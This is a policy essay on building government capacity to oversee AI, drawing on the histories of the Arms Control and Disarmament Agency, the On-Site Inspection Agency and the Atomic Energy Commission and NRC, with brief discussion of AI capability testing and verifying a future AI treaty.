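Emergency powers are the most dangerous because they can remove the limits on every other capacity. The 1942 law applied to all the Commerce Department's records "notwithstanding any other provision of law", and that department now includes the federal AI testing centre and BIS. A similar law today would let other agencies obtain the centre's confidential test results and companies' reports to BIS, despite any assurances those companies had received.

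### Whether some capacities only protect

Winter and Bullock claim that many capacities protect citizens without equally threatening them. This requires only that the possible harm be smaller than the possible benefit. If a capacity does 1 unit of good under a government that uses it well and 0.25 units of harm under one that does not, its expected benefit exceeds its expected harm when the chance of good use is above 20% (0.25/1.25). Even advocates who expect to dislike most future governments could support such a capacity.

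The claim fits tests of whether models help people make pathogens well. Securing model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, is a harder case. Better security stops foreign spies and criminals from stealing a dangerous model. Winter and Bullock add that a government's control over how people use models built in its territory depends largely on preventing such theft. This reassures advocates who fear terrorists, but those who fear domination may worry about a government that can keep the strongest models for itself.

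Winter and Bullock also want agencies to set up secure ways of sharing information before an emergency. Supporters of the Federal Reports Act of December 1942 also wanted agencies to share information, so that businesses would not have to fill in the same forms repeatedly, and they included rules to protect confidential data. Law enforcement agencies and regulators then tried to use the act to get information for their own investigations. The dispute continued until 1961, when the Supreme Court ruled against the confidentiality of census answers in an antitrust case, and Congress restored the protection the following year. A sharing system for AI would probably attract similar requests, especially if it held companies' private safety reports.

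Even the proposed tests of whether AI systems refuse illegal orders could be misused. A president who wanted obedient systems could use the results to choose the ones that refused least. The tests would still be useful if the government respected a ban on systems that failed them, and Congress could use them to see which systems to worry about.

Winter and Bullock's claim therefore holds for only some of their proposals. It is weakest for measurement, because a ranking of models from safest to most dangerous also helps someone looking for the most dangerous one.

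### Testing a model's ability to attack

This problem is most serious for offensive cyber ability, a model's skill at breaking into computers. Testers give the model a set of systems with known flaws and count how many it can break into. To find the limit of its ability, they may remove its safeguards, connect it to hacking tools and revise their instructions until its score stops improving. This gives them a ranking of models and a tested way to get the best performance from each. A military hacking unit would want both and could use them with almost no further work.

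Tests on real software can also uncover flaws that nobody has fixed. Winter and Bullock cite reports that Anthropic's Mythos Preview found "thousands of zero-day vulnerabilities", which are flaws unknown to the software's makers. A government with early access to such a model could warn the makers, or keep some of the flaws secret and use them to break into other people's systems.

How much a civilian testing centre adds to this danger depends on what the government could do without it. The NSA already has skilled hackers and early access to frontier models, so it could rank the models itself. The centre's work would probably save it some time but give it little new ability. The centre's results could be much more useful to hospitals and small software companies, which cannot test an unreleased model themselves. In a country without an experienced intelligence agency, however, a new testing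 centre might employ most of the government's experts on AI hacking, so advocates there would have more reason to worry about who could give it orders.

The benefit to defenders also depends on whether they receive the results. If testers tell software makers about flaws promptly, the makers can fix them before criminals or governments use them. If an intelligence agency keeps the results secret, the government gains a means of attack while its own citizens' computers remain exposed. Publishing everything would help criminals too, so testers would need to share the details privately with the makers and publish only a general warning.

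The current framework's secrecy makes it hard for outsiders to tell what the NSA does with the flaws it finds. De Mooy wants the government to publish yearly figures on how many models it reviewed, how long the reviews took and how they ended. Those figures would help expose arbitrary delays, but an agency could publish all of them and still keep flaws for its own use. An independent inspector would need to know when the agency found each flaw and when it told the software's maker to detect that.

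## An arms control agency under presidents who doubted arms control

Supporters of nuclear arms control once chose to build an institution that their opponents might later run. In September 1961, at President John F. Kennedy's request, Congress created the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency (ACDA) to study, negotiate and help verify limits on weapons. It lasted until 1999. Several of the presidents it served distrusted it, and some of its leaders had a low opinion of the treaties their predecessors had negotiated.

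### A separate voice for arms control

Kennedy had complained that the Eisenhower administration had fewer than 100 people studying disarmament, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *25 years in arms control's bureaucratic trenches* (1986). His supporters also worried about having such people work in the State Department, whose main job is to keep up good relations with other countries. Pressing Pakistan about nuclear weapons or accusing Moscow of breaking a treaty harms those relations. Graham (2008), a diplomat with a long career at ACDA, argues in his Senate statement *A Return to Arms Control and Non-Proliferation Process* that the department usually puts good relations ahead of arms control when the two conflict. The law therefore made ACDA's director the president's principal adviser on arms control.

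Robert Lovett, a former defence secretary, told Congress that the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency (ACDA) might become "a Mecca for a wide variety of screwballs". Krepon, a former member of its staff, writes in *ACDA*, a short history, that the administration reassured sceptics by choosing prominent Republicans to run the agency and putting Lovett on its advisory committee. Halsted (1993) recalls in *Arms Proliferation Grows, But Where Are Controls?* that the agency had fewer than 200 staff and a budget below $10 million, less than a fifth of what the Pentagon reportedly spent on marching bands.

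ACDA soon had its first success, the Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963. American, British and Soviet negotiators had sought a ban on all nuclear tests since 1958, but the sensors of the time could not reliably distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake. In 1962 ACDA's staff drafted an alternative that still allowed underground tests, and this became the treaty. Goodby, in *The US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency in 1961–63*, thinks that without the agency Kennedy, who was assassinated in his first term, would probably have put off the key decisions until a second. Goodby worked on the test ban at ACDA and may overrate the agency's role, though he gives much of the credit to Kennedy and to British pressure. He says the agency's success depended on a president who protected its right to give independent advice and on directors who stood up to larger departments.

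The agency then played the leading American role in negotiating the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty, which commits most countries not to acquire nuclear weapons. Graham says ACDA argued for it almost alone, against a State Department that wanted a shared NATO nuclear force instead. Goodby remembers the department differently and traces the treaty to Secretary of State Dean Rusk's interest in stopping the spread of nuclear weapons. Either way, Rusk supported the agency, and presidents were willing to sign what it negotiated.

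Richard Nixon wanted an arms control agreement but did not trust ACDA to make one. ACDA's director, Gerard Smith, led the American delegation to the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT), which produced the first limits on long-range nuclear missiles in 1972. But Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, also negotiated privately with Moscow without telling Smith. When ACDA wanted to limit missiles that carry several warheads, Kissinger overruled it. According to Halsted, Kissinger later admitted that this was a mistake. Smith had a legal right to advise the president, but it gave him little influence because Nixon preferred Kissinger's advice.

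### Cuts, dismissals and new management

ACDA's officials publicly defended the 1972 agreements, including the loopholes they had warned about, but this did little to protect them. When Senator Henry Jackson attacked the terms, Nixon and Kissinger put part of the blame on arms controllers. After the 1972 election, the administration dismissed 20% of the agency's employees and cut its budget by a third, or by 30% in Graham's account. The White House spokesman now described ACDA as "a research and staffing agency".

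The next director, Fred Iklé, was a defence intellectual who doubted the value of arms control. Graham credits him with restoring the agency by the mid-1970s. Krepon stresses that Iklé's arrival brought in new analysts and began a split between strong supporters and opponents of strategic arms control. Both accounts can be true, since an agency can regain staff and influence while becoming more divided over its goals. The recovery was therefore a mixed gain for supporters of arms control.

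Jimmy Carter appointed a committed negotiator, Paul Warnke, who was attacked so heavily that he left in late 1978 to avoid distracting from the coming fight over a second SALT treaty. After Ronald Reagan took office, people who disliked that treaty took charge of ACDA, the agency that had negotiated it. Krepon recalls that ACDA usually sided with Pentagon officials who wanted to block agreements, against State Department officials who wanted to reach them. Halsted, who had been ACDA's spokesman under Carter, says the agency lost its negotiating role and much of its ability to do research.

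In 1986 Smith told the Monitor that over the previous four years the agency's influence had been "nil, maybe negative". Kenneth Adelman, then its director, replied that arms treaties did not guarantee peace, and that SALT II had led the United States to relax its defences while the Soviet Union pulled ahead. He also pointed out that Reagan had got Moscow to discuss real reductions. A year later Reagan signed a treaty that eliminated a whole class of missiles, which gave Adelman's reply some support and showed that critics of earlier treaties did not necessarily oppose every treaty.

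### Detecting violations, for and against treaties

*Verification* means checking whether the other side is keeping an agreement. Arms controllers need it because few governments will give up weapons on trust. Opponents of arms control also need it, because they can cite any violation it uncovers as an argument against the next agreement.

In 1983 American satellites detected a large radar that the Soviet Union was building near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia, far from the border it faced. The 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty required each side to place new early-warning radars on its borders, facing outwards, because a radar deep inside the country could also help direct a defence against missiles. Reagan listed the Krasnoyarsk radar in his January 1984 report to Congress on Soviet violations, and opponents of arms control cited it for years afterwards. When Reagan announced in 1986 that the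 United States would no longer observe the SALT limits, he gave Soviet violations as one of his reasons.

But the charge about the Krasnoyarsk radar was correct. In 1989 the Soviet foreign minister admitted that the radar broke the treaty, and Moscow agreed to dismantle it. Supporters of the treaty had as much reason as opponents to want the radar found. The same report accused the Soviet Union of supplying toxin weapons used in South-East Asia, based on a "yellow rain" that many scientists later identified as bee droppings. Better expertise would have helped the arms controllers on yellow rain by weakening a false accusation, but it could not have helped them on Krasnoyarsk, because the finding that hurt them was accurate.

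ACDA had special responsibility for judging and reporting compliance. Graham says its verification staff had been in their own bureau for 16 years when the agency negotiated its merger into the State Department in 1997. That means the bureau began in about 1981, when Reagan took office. So his administration created the verification bureau, or at least kept it, even though it reduced ACDA's negotiating and research work.

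Even *Abolish the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency* (Tierney 1995), written for the conservative Heritage Foundation, proposed keeping some of ACDA's verification experts by moving them to a bipartisan commission that would advise the Senate on whether treaties were verifiable. The bureau they worked in cost about $9.6 million, or 16% of ACDA's budget. An earlier Heritage paper, *The State Department and Arms Control*, had suggested moving some of the State Department's arms control work into ACDA to reduce the department's influence over technical questions. Conservatives at Heritage could evidently see ACDA as an ally when people they trusted ran it.

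### An inspectorate in five months

On 8 December 1987 Reagan and the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty. It banned ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres and let each country send inspectors to the other's missile sites. In May 1988 Senate leaders postponed debate on the treaty until the two governments had settled disputes over inspection rights. The Senate then approved it by 93 votes to 5. The inspections let senators who had spent years hearing about Krasnoyarsk vote for an agreement that did not depend on trusting Moscow. The treaty would probably have passed with weaker inspections, though, because a famously anti-communist president had negotiated it.

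The US government had no body that could carry out the inspections. On 15 January 1988, Reagan ordered the Defense Department to create one, and the On-Site Inspection Agency (OSIA) was formed 11 days later. Its first director, Brigadier General Roland Lajoie, started on 1 February, and about 40 staff joined him a week later in temporary offices in Washington. According to an official history hosted by the Federation of American Scientists, planners expected the work to need up to 400 people and more than $120 million a year. That sum was about twice ACDA's 1995 budget.

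Inspections began on 1 July, five months after Lajoie arrived. In the first 60 days, teams of ten Americans had the right to check what was held at 130 Soviet sites in the Soviet Union, Czechoslovakia and East Germany. Later teams watched the destruction of missiles or returned to sites at short notice. OSIA's other main task was to escort Soviet inspectors around 31 American sites. The FBI chose one of Lajoie's deputies to handle counterintelligence, since the Soviet inspectors might learn about more than missiles.

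Up to 30 Americans also permanently watched the gates of a missile factory at Votkinsk, about a thousand kilometres east of Moscow. The factory had made the banned SS-20 and still made the SS-25, which the treaty allowed. The Moscow Times' *How 2 Cold War Foes Implemented the INF Treaty* explains that the two missiles were so similar that the Soviets might have hidden an SS-20 inside the slightly larger SS-25, and a satellite could not have ruled that out.

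In time OSIA carried out 452 inspections and escorted 270 foreign teams, according to a summary also hosted by the Federation of American Scientists. Repetition makes cheating harder. If each inspection has an independent 10% chance of discovering a hidden missile, 20 inspections have an 88% chance of discovering it. (A real cheater would try to move the missile between visits, so the true figure would be lower.)

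The government could build OSIA in five months because it already employed most of the people it needed. OSIA took officers who had commanded or served in American missile units, former military attachés in Moscow, specialists in the Soviet Union and experienced Russian linguists. ACDA's director appointed Lajoie's principal deputy, George Rueckert, who had helped to negotiate the treaty. The government had trained many of OSIA's staff to fight or spy on the Soviet Union, so in this case it repurposed military expertise for arms control.

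By 1996 the new agency's duties had grown to include inspections for treaties on nuclear testing, conventional forces in Europe and long-range nuclear weapons, according to the U.S. Government Manual's *On-Site Inspection Agency* (1996).

### How ACDA lost its independence

By the end of the Cold War, ACDA was struggling. The Stimson Center's *The U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency* (1992), which Krepon co-wrote, found that experienced staff were leaving, often for other parts of the government, and that most arms control ambassadors now worked at the State Department. It still concluded that the Chemical Weapons Convention would probably not have been ready for signature without ACDA's expertise and institutional memory. It recommended refocusing the agency on weapons of mass destruction.

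Tierney, who worked at ACDA from 1981 to 1993, drew the opposite conclusion. He argued that the main treaties were finished and would take decades to carry out, so too little was left to negotiate to justify a separate agency costing $61.2 million a year. He also argued that arms control is one way of protecting a country, and that the government should not pay an agency to advocate it as the preferred one. That objection has some force, but ACDA's founders had wanted a counterweight to the Pentagon, which has an institutional interest in weapons.

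Supporters replied that arms control would lose priority inside larger departments. The agency's opponents agreed and welcomed the change. Krepon says Senator Jesse Helms, who chaired the Foreign Relations Committee, correctly expected the merger to reduce arms control's influence. Helms could hold up the Chemical Weapons Convention, and the Clinton administration needed the Senate's approval by early 1997 to have a full say in the convention's inspection rules. In December 1996 the White House told ACDA's director, John Holum, that the agency could not stay independent. Holum asked his closest advisers whether to "negotiate or fight", and all of them chose to negotiate.

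ACDA secured good terms on paper for its merger into the State Department. A new under secretary of state would attend every National Security Council meeting on arms control and could send the president a dissenting memo, which the secretary of state would have to forward. Verification staff would keep some independence. ACDA's officials wanted the terms to bind later administrations, so they insisted on a presidential directive, which Clinton issued in June 1998. ACDA closed on 1 April 1999.

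The terms did not last long. Graham says that George W. Bush's administration appointed officials who had little interest in arms control, and that in 2005 it merged the arms control and non-proliferation bureaus, ending what remained of the bargain. Graham had spent years at ACDA and disagreed with Bush's policies, so he is not neutral, but his comparison with 1973 is important. Nixon had cut the agency without abolishing it, so Iklé could rebuild it from the structure that remained. After 1999, a sympathetic president had no comparable structure to revive.

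Arms controllers got a lasting treaty in return. Krepon calls the convention, which few governments now defy, a bulwark against chemical weapons. Trading a declining agency for a ban that Helms could otherwise have blocked may have been sensible, even for people who had spent their careers building the agency.

### What remained in 2026

The State Department rebuilt some capacity. In 2010 it set up a new bureau for arms control and verification, which had 141 employees in 2014. New START, signed the same year the bureau was created, limited American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons and provided for inspections. But the department has rearranged the offices involved four times since the late 1990s, according to the Arms Control Association's *State Reorganization to Merge Arms Control, Nonproliferation Offices*. The Foreign Service Journal (2009) had also pointed out that the department's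 personnel system suited diplomats who rotate between posts better than specialists who stay.

In July 2025 Secretary of State Marco Rubio merged the arms control and non-proliferation bureaus again. DiNanno (2026), the under secretary in charge, officially defends the change in *Arms Control and Transforming International Security Functions at the State Department*, arguing that the old bureaus had often worked against each other. Schwartz and Wier (2025), two former officials from the Biden years, partly agree in *One Beneficial Idea in the Trump Administration's Plans*. They found the old division hard to explain but thought money and staff would matter much more than the number of bureaus.

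The department was losing staff at the same time. Alex Bell, a former official, said in a news report reposted by OAIMA, a trade association, that the July layoffs had removed "key experts on nuclear testing, nuclear verification" and fissile material. In The Foreign Service Journal (2025), a senior adviser on chemical and biological weapons, with a portfolio worth more than $50 million, described getting a layoff notice on 11 July. The whole senior diplomatic service shrank from about 1,200 people in January 2025 to 725 in October 2026, according to CBS News' *Shrinking of diplomatic ranks has weakened U.S. overseas influence, report says*. None of these accounts gives the number of arms control specialists before and after the layoffs, so it is uncertain how many were lost.

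When New START expired in February 2026, the United States and Russia were left without a limit on their long-range nuclear weapons for the first time in decades (Lewis and Stein, 2026, *(Just Like) New START is Over*). DiNanno told the Senate that the treaty allowed no further extension, and that it had left out both China's weapons and Russia's shorter-range ones. The Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026) replies that Vladimir Putin had offered to keep observing the main limits during negotiations, and that Trump turned this down. DiNanno is right about the treaty's text, but an informal arrangement did not need an extension clause. The limits lapsed because the administration had decided that the treaty no longer served the United States, not because of a lack of experts.

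Expertise would matter if the government changed its mind about arms control. The Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) reported that Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen in November 2026 and agreed to hold a dialogue on nuclear risks, though their statement set out no steps towards limits. The next day a Russian deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, saw no basis yet for formal disarmament talks, according to Vedomosti's *Рябков* (2026). If talks do begin, American officials will have to work out what they could verify. The Arms Control Association's *The Vanishing Infrastructure of Arms Control* (2026) calls the ability to do this "pre-negotiation capacity" and says the government has lost it, along with trained staff and working relationships.

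Some of the inspection side survives in the Defense Department, which absorbed OSIA into a larger agency in 1998. But experience is fading there too, because New START inspections stopped during the pandemic in 2020 and never resumed. American inspectors have not worked at a Russian nuclear base for more than six years.

### Preserved option or easy target

ACDA's supporters can argue that it preserved expertise under hostile presidents until a friendlier one could use it. The agency lost a fifth of its staff after 1972 and had sceptical leaders in the 1980s, but it still did much of the technical work for the Chemical Weapons Convention. In 1993, according to Graham, it was for a long time the only agency that wanted to extend a moratorium on nuclear tests, and Clinton extended it. Critics can argue that supporters had gathered their experts in one small, visible agency, where an unfriendly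 president could dismiss them or appoint their opponents to lead them. The dates of the main agreements help to decide between these arguments.

| Period | ACDA's position | Main agreements |
|---|---|---|
| Kennedy and Johnson, 1961–68 | Strong; drafts and negotiates treaties | Limited Test Ban (1963), Outer Space (1967), Non-Proliferation (1968) |
| Nixon's first term, 1969–72 | Leads the official talks; Kissinger bypasses it | SALT I and Anti-Ballistic Missile (1972) |
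| Nixon and Ford, 1973–76 | Cut, then rebuilt under Iklé | Threshold Test Ban (1974) |
| Carter, 1977–80 | Leads talks under heavy attack | SALT II (1979, never ratified) |
| Reagan, 1981–88 | Sceptics in charge | INF (1987) |
| Bush, 1989–92 | Reduced role; leads on chemical weapons | Conventional Forces in Europe (1990), START I (1991) |
| Clinton, 1993–99 | Brief revival, then merger | Non-Proliferation Treaty extension (1995), Comprehensive Test Ban (1996) |

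The INF Treaty and START I, which made the deepest cuts in nuclear weapons, came when ACDA was weak, while SALT II failed under a president who supported it. New START came a decade after the agency closed. A strong ACDA was therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for a treaty, and what presidents and Soviet leaders wanted mattered more. The agency probably made its greatest difference on subjects that larger departments neglected, such as chemical disarmament and the spread of nuclear weapons.

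The critics' reading also requires that a captured ACDA did harm. Its hostile leaders in the 1980s argued against agreements, but the Pentagon was already doing so, and Reagan signed the INF Treaty anyway. Presidents who broadly supported the agency's mission (Kennedy, Johnson, Carter and Clinton) held office for about 17.5 of its 37.5 years. By the earlier break-even reasoning, the agency was worth having if the harm it did in an average hostile year was less than about seven-eighths of the good it did in an average friendly year. Smith's assessment, "nil, maybe negative", suggests that it met that test easily.

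This calculation omits the harm that capture did. While sceptics ran ACDA, supporters of arms control had no equivalent body elsewhere in government, and the agency's official status gave the sceptics' views extra authority. Supporters might have done better to place some experts in Congress or in independent institutes. The Stimson Center found that by 1992 expertise had spread widely through the executive branch, which made ACDA less special but also made any single purge less damaging.

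### Preparing to verify an AI treaty

No treaty limits frontier AI, so an AI inspectorate would have nothing to inspect. Diplomats have come closest to agreeing on such limits for AI in nuclear weapons. In November, The Moscow Times' *Russia, China and U.S. in Talks to Curb AI Use* (2026) relayed a report that the three governments were discussing a commitment to restrict AI in their nuclear arsenals, but the Arms Control Association's account of the Shenzhen statement mentions no such commitment.

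The United States set up OSIA in five months once it had a treaty, but an AI inspectorate would need earlier preparation. OSIA had a list of sites, large metal objects to count and a pool of officers who already knew the missiles. Inspectors for an AI treaty would have to find out what a data centre was computing, and a trained model is a file that someone can copy. Governments could recruit these inspectors late, but they could not invent the methods in five months, so advocates have reason to ask for that work before there is a treaty.

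Scientists began technical talks on verification in 1958, but the 1963 test ban treaty still left out underground tests, largely because nobody could verify a ban on them well enough. The superpowers went on testing underground for decades. An AI treaty might similarly cover only what inspectors could check when it was negotiated, such as the number of chips in a building, and leave out what the chips were used for. Verification research done before any government wants a treaty could expand what inspectors are able to check, so it is one of the better things for advocates to support under an unsympathetic administration.

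Advocates should expect that administration to use the results for its own purposes. The State Department's new Bureau of Emerging Threats handles AI, and DiNanno describes its work as promoting American AI security as the world's standard and "imposing costs on adversaries" who misuse AI. Officials there might first use verification methods to accuse China, then cite the accusation as a reason to race. The Krasnoyarsk radar was visible from space, and Moscow eventually admitted the violation. Evidence about a secret AI training run would be harder to show the public and easier to exaggerate, so a false charge could go uncorrected for longer. Having independent scientists examine the evidence would partly address this problem.

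The same administration also wants verification for agreements it supports. DiNanno told the Senate that his staff were trying to build an AI system to verify the ban on biological weapons, in line with a proposal Trump had made at the United Nations. Like Heritage's plan to keep ACDA's verification experts, this suggests that verification can attract support from people who reject most of the advocates' other aims.

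Governments may find it harder to keep AI experts than nuclear arms control experts. When ACDA declined, many of its specialists moved to other government departments, so the state kept their knowledge. Engineers who leave an AI testing centre may join the better-paying companies they used to test, and a later government would have to bid against those companies to get them back.

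## Nuclear regulators that promoted and restrained the same technology

The arms control agency had one mission, whether or not its leaders supported it. The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which ran American nuclear policy until 1975, had to promote nuclear power and also keep it safe, and those goals could conflict. CAISI has a mild version of this problem, because it evaluates AI models and also defends American companies against foreign regulation.

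### Two jobs in one agency

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 opened nuclear technology to private companies. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which later took over the regulatory work of the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), the act required the AEC to "encourage widespread participation" in peaceful uses of atomic energy and to write rules protecting the public from radiation. Officials knew a serious accident could destroy the young industry, but they feared strict rules would drive investors away. In 1955 Commissioner Willard Libby warned that "this great benefit to mankind will be killed aborning by unnecessary regulation".

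The two duties conflicted the next year, as a longer history by the NRC describes. A group of utilities led by Detroit Edison applied to build an experimental type of reactor within 30 miles of both Detroit and Toledo. The AEC's panel of outside experts, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, found too little information to be confident that the reactor could run there without endangering the public. The AEC's chairman, Lewis Strauss, told Congress he would attend the groundbreaking, although the agency had not yet decided on the permit. The AEC refused to show the experts' report to Michigan's governor, and offered it to its congressional oversight committee only if the committee kept it confidential. The commissioners then voted three to one to grant a conditional permit. Harold Vance, who voted for it, admitted that the commissioners would not ordinarily grant one before they were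 satisfied about safety, but said waiting might delay "a very important program".

The experts had done their job, but the officials who weighed their advice also wanted the reactor. The NRC's history gives a plausible reason why officials tended to favor construction over safety. They found it easier to assume that someone would eventually answer the safety questions than that someone would build the reactors. Building a reactor also showed visible progress, while leaving a safety question unanswered might never cause a problem.

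Congressional staff considered splitting the AEC at the time, but advised against it because a purely regulatory agency would struggle to recruit qualified people. Congress instead gave the expert committee a basis in law, made its licensing reports public and required a public hearing on every reactor application. It attached these reforms to a 1957 accident insurance law that the AEC wanted too much to oppose.

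### What the AEC chose to study and to hide

Utilities ordered 20 reactors in 1966 and 31 in 1967. Many of the new designs were around 1,000 megawatts, although utilities had no experience operating reactors larger than about 200. In a reactor that large, a molten core might break through the containment building, so public safety depended on the emergency cooling system working. The AEC was building a test reactor in Idaho to study this kind of accident. But it diverted money from that project and other safety research to the fast breeder reactor, a more advanced design that AEC leaders hoped would provide almost unlimited energy. The AEC's regulatory staff and the expert committee complained.

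In late 1970 and early 1971, researchers in Idaho tried a small version of the test. They heated a nine-inch model of a reactor core, let the cooling water escape through a break, and then injected emergency coolant. Steam pressure blocked the flow, and about 90% of the coolant ran out through the break without reaching the core. A real core was 144 inches long and differed in other ways, so the test did not prove that the emergency systems in power plants would fail. But the result surprised the researchers and cast doubt on the AEC's methods for predicting what would happen in an accident.

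The AEC tried to keep the results from the public and even from its congressional committee. Utilities were pressing it for faster licensing, and its chairman was seeking President Nixon's support for the breeder reactor. In June 1971, the AEC issued interim cooling rules before its own task force had finished studying the problem. The results came out anyway, and the AEC had to hold hearings that took 135 days and produced more than 22,000 pages of transcript. The hearings revealed that the AEC's own experts disagreed about the rules. The final rules included small but important changes.

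Although it also promoted nuclear energy, the AEC issued interim rules that forced some plants to run at lower power, and its staff often imposed requirements that the industry opposed. Its dual role did the most damage to decisions about what to research and what to disclose. A safety group that wants to know whether promotion is distorting CAISSI's work should therefore look at which tests it funds and which results it withholds, as well as how many testers it employs.

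### Why Congress split the AEC

By the early 1970s, critics were comparing the Atomic Energy Commission to a fox guarding a henhouse. After the Arab oil embargo of 1973, Nixon also wanted a separate regulator, but because he hoped that an agency with only one job would license reactors faster. Splitting the commission therefore appealed both to people who wanted stricter regulation and to people who wanted more reactors.

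In its report *Energy Reorganization Act of 1974*, the Senate Committee on Government Operations called the AEC's regulatory division "weak and undernourished". The division had 1,400 of the agency's 7,439 employees. In 1974 it received $54 million, or 14% of what the AEC spent on developing and regulating civilian reactors, up from 4% in 1969. The AEC's laboratories and other technical facilities were worth $9.7 billion, but the regulators had one laboratory, worth $1.7 million.

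The administration's bill would have left the new regulator dependent on the development agency's researchers or outside contractors. The committee added an office of safety research with its own staff, so regulators could investigate a problem even if the promoters preferred not to. It also wanted the regulator to provide safety studies to citizens' groups that challenged a licence.

President Gerald Ford signed the act on 11 October 1974. The NRC and the new Energy Research and Development Administration opened the following January (Wellock and Boyle, *Atomic Fission*, 2025). The development agency became part of the Department of Energy in 1977.

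Independence gave the NRC a clearer purpose but did not ensure competence. In March 1979 a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. The operators misread the situation and reduced the emergency cooling, and about half of the core melted. The containment building held, and very little radiation escaped. Similar malfunctions had occurred at other plants, but nobody had put the information together. After the accident, the NRC set up an office to study operating data, stationed at least two inspectors at every plant and tightened operator training.

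### How opponents used the regulator

The reforms of 1957 and the environmental laws of the 1970s let opponents of nuclear power use the government's expertise for their own purposes. The Union of Concerned Scientists first campaigned on weapons and pollution. It turned to reactors after Daniel Ford, an activist, showed its members that the AEC's expert committee expected excessive radioactive releases from the Pilgrim reactor in Massachusetts, according to *Challenging the Atomic Energy Commission* (2019).

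Opponents won their most important court case under the National Environmental Policy Act, the environmental review law that Tabarrok blames for obstructing clean energy. The AEC planned to rely on other agencies' assessments and have its licensing boards consider environmental questions only if somebody raised them. It feared that doing more would delay licences and overwhelm its staff. Environmentalists sued over the Calvert Cliffs plant in Maryland. In *Calvert Cliffs' Coordinating Committee, Inc. v. U.S. Atomic Energy Commission* (1971), the D.C. Circuit ruled that the AEC's reading of the law "makes a mockery of the Act" and said the agency could not sit back "like an umpire" and had to investigate environmental effects itself. *Resources*, a magazine on environmental economics, reported that the AEC would have to reconsider permits from before March 1971.

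The AEC's new chairman, James Schlesinger, chose not to appeal. He told the industry not to expect his agency to fight its "political, social, and commercial battles". Opponents had changed the agency's duties without winning over its leaders.

They could also get improvements without winning a case. Nuclear plants discharge warm water, which can harm fish, and utilities at first refused to pay for cooling towers. The utilities relented when they found that lawsuits, postponements and bad publicity cost more than the towers. By 1971 most new plants on inland waterways included cooling systems.

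Delay could also end a project. After Three Mile Island, the NRC required each utility to prepare an evacuation plan with state and local officials. New York refused to take part in planning for the Shoreham plant on Long Island, and its owner eventually agreed never to operate it. Massachusetts tried the same tactic against the Seabrook plant, just across the border in New Hampshire. In 1988 the NRC changed its rules so that it could assess a plan written by the utility alone, and licensed Seabrook two years later.

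### How much of the cost came from regulation

Supporters of nuclear power argue that these procedures made reactors unaffordable and left the country burning coal. The potential loss was large. A 1,000-megawatt reactor running 60% of the time produces about 5.3 million megawatt-hours a year. If coal supplies that electricity instead, at roughly a tonne of carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour, each year of delay adds about five million tonnes of emissions. The NRC's history compares an early plant with a late one:

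| | Yankee Rowe, Massachusetts | Seabrook, New Hampshire |
|---|---|---|
| Applied for a construction permit | 1956 | 1973 |
| Received an operating licence | 1960 | 1990 |
| Capacity | 175 megawatts | 1,150 megawatts |
| Construction cost | About $39 million | Over $6 billion |
| Cost per kilowatt | About $220 | Over $5,200 |

Each kilowatt at Seabrook cost about 23 times as much. Consumer prices rose a little more than fourfold between 1960 and 1990, so the real increase was about fivefold. Delay probably explains much of this increase, because a utility pays interest while it waits. At 10% interest, a dollar borrowed at the start grows to $1.46 after four years and $5.05 after 17. Utilities spread their spending over the construction period, so the actual effect was smaller. Seabrook was also one of the most bitterly contested plants in the country, so it doesn't represent the average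 reactor.

Regulation was not the only cause of the higher costs. In the 1960s, before Calvert Cliffs, General Electric and Westinghouse underestimated costs and lost hundreds of millions of dollars on complete plants they had sold at fixed prices. They also designed reactors much larger than any they had run, and utilities that did the same with coal plants had trouble too. After the oil embargo, demand for electricity grew more slowly, which reduced the need for new plants of any kind. Utilities placed their last orders in 1978, the year before Three Mile Island. The rules that followed the accident therefore can't explain why orders stopped, though they may help explain why orders did not resume.

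A lack of state capacity caused some of the delay in issuing permits. Between 1965 and 1970, the AEC's regulatory staff grew by about 50% while its caseload grew by about 600%, so each employee had nearly five times as much work. The average time to process a construction permit rose from about a year to more than 18 months. More staff might have helped both the utilities waiting for permits and the people worried about whether the designs were safe.

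Donald Trump has put most of the blame on the NRC. In Executive Order 14300, published in the Federal Register as *Ordering the Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2025), he argues that the NRC gains from slow reviews because it charges applicants by the hour. He also contrasts the 133 completed reactors authorised between 1954 and 1978 with the two authorised since then that have entered commercial operation. This comparison exaggerates the NRC's role, because for years after 1978 nobody applied to build a reactor. But the NRC's own history calls the complexity of licensing "a major deterrent", so regulation probably discouraged some applications. The historical evidence shows that procedures delayed some plants and raised their costs, but not how much regulation contributed overall.

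### Redirecting the NRC

In 2024 Congress passed the ADVANCE Act with bipartisan support. The act requires the NRC to regulate efficiently and in a way that "does not unnecessarily limit" nuclear energy or its benefits. Trump went further in his order of 23 May 2025, writing that the NRC's mission "shall include facilitating nuclear power", a duty that does not appear in the passage of the act he quotes. He also told the NRC to weigh the economic and national security benefits of nuclear power alongside safety. This partly restored the AEC's dual role of promoting and regulating nuclear power, which Congress had ended 50 years earlier.

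The order gave the NRC 18 months to rewrite its regulations and no more than 18 months to decide on any new reactor. It also told the agency to cut staff, but allowed the teams that license new reactors to grow. Three weeks later Trump dismissed Christopher Hanson, a Democratic commissioner who had chaired the NRC under Biden. Hanson said the president had given no cause. The Supreme Court's 2026 ruling on the Federal Trade Commission makes such dismissals harder to challenge. The remaining commissioners could reasonably conclude that they might lose their jobs if they resisted the order.

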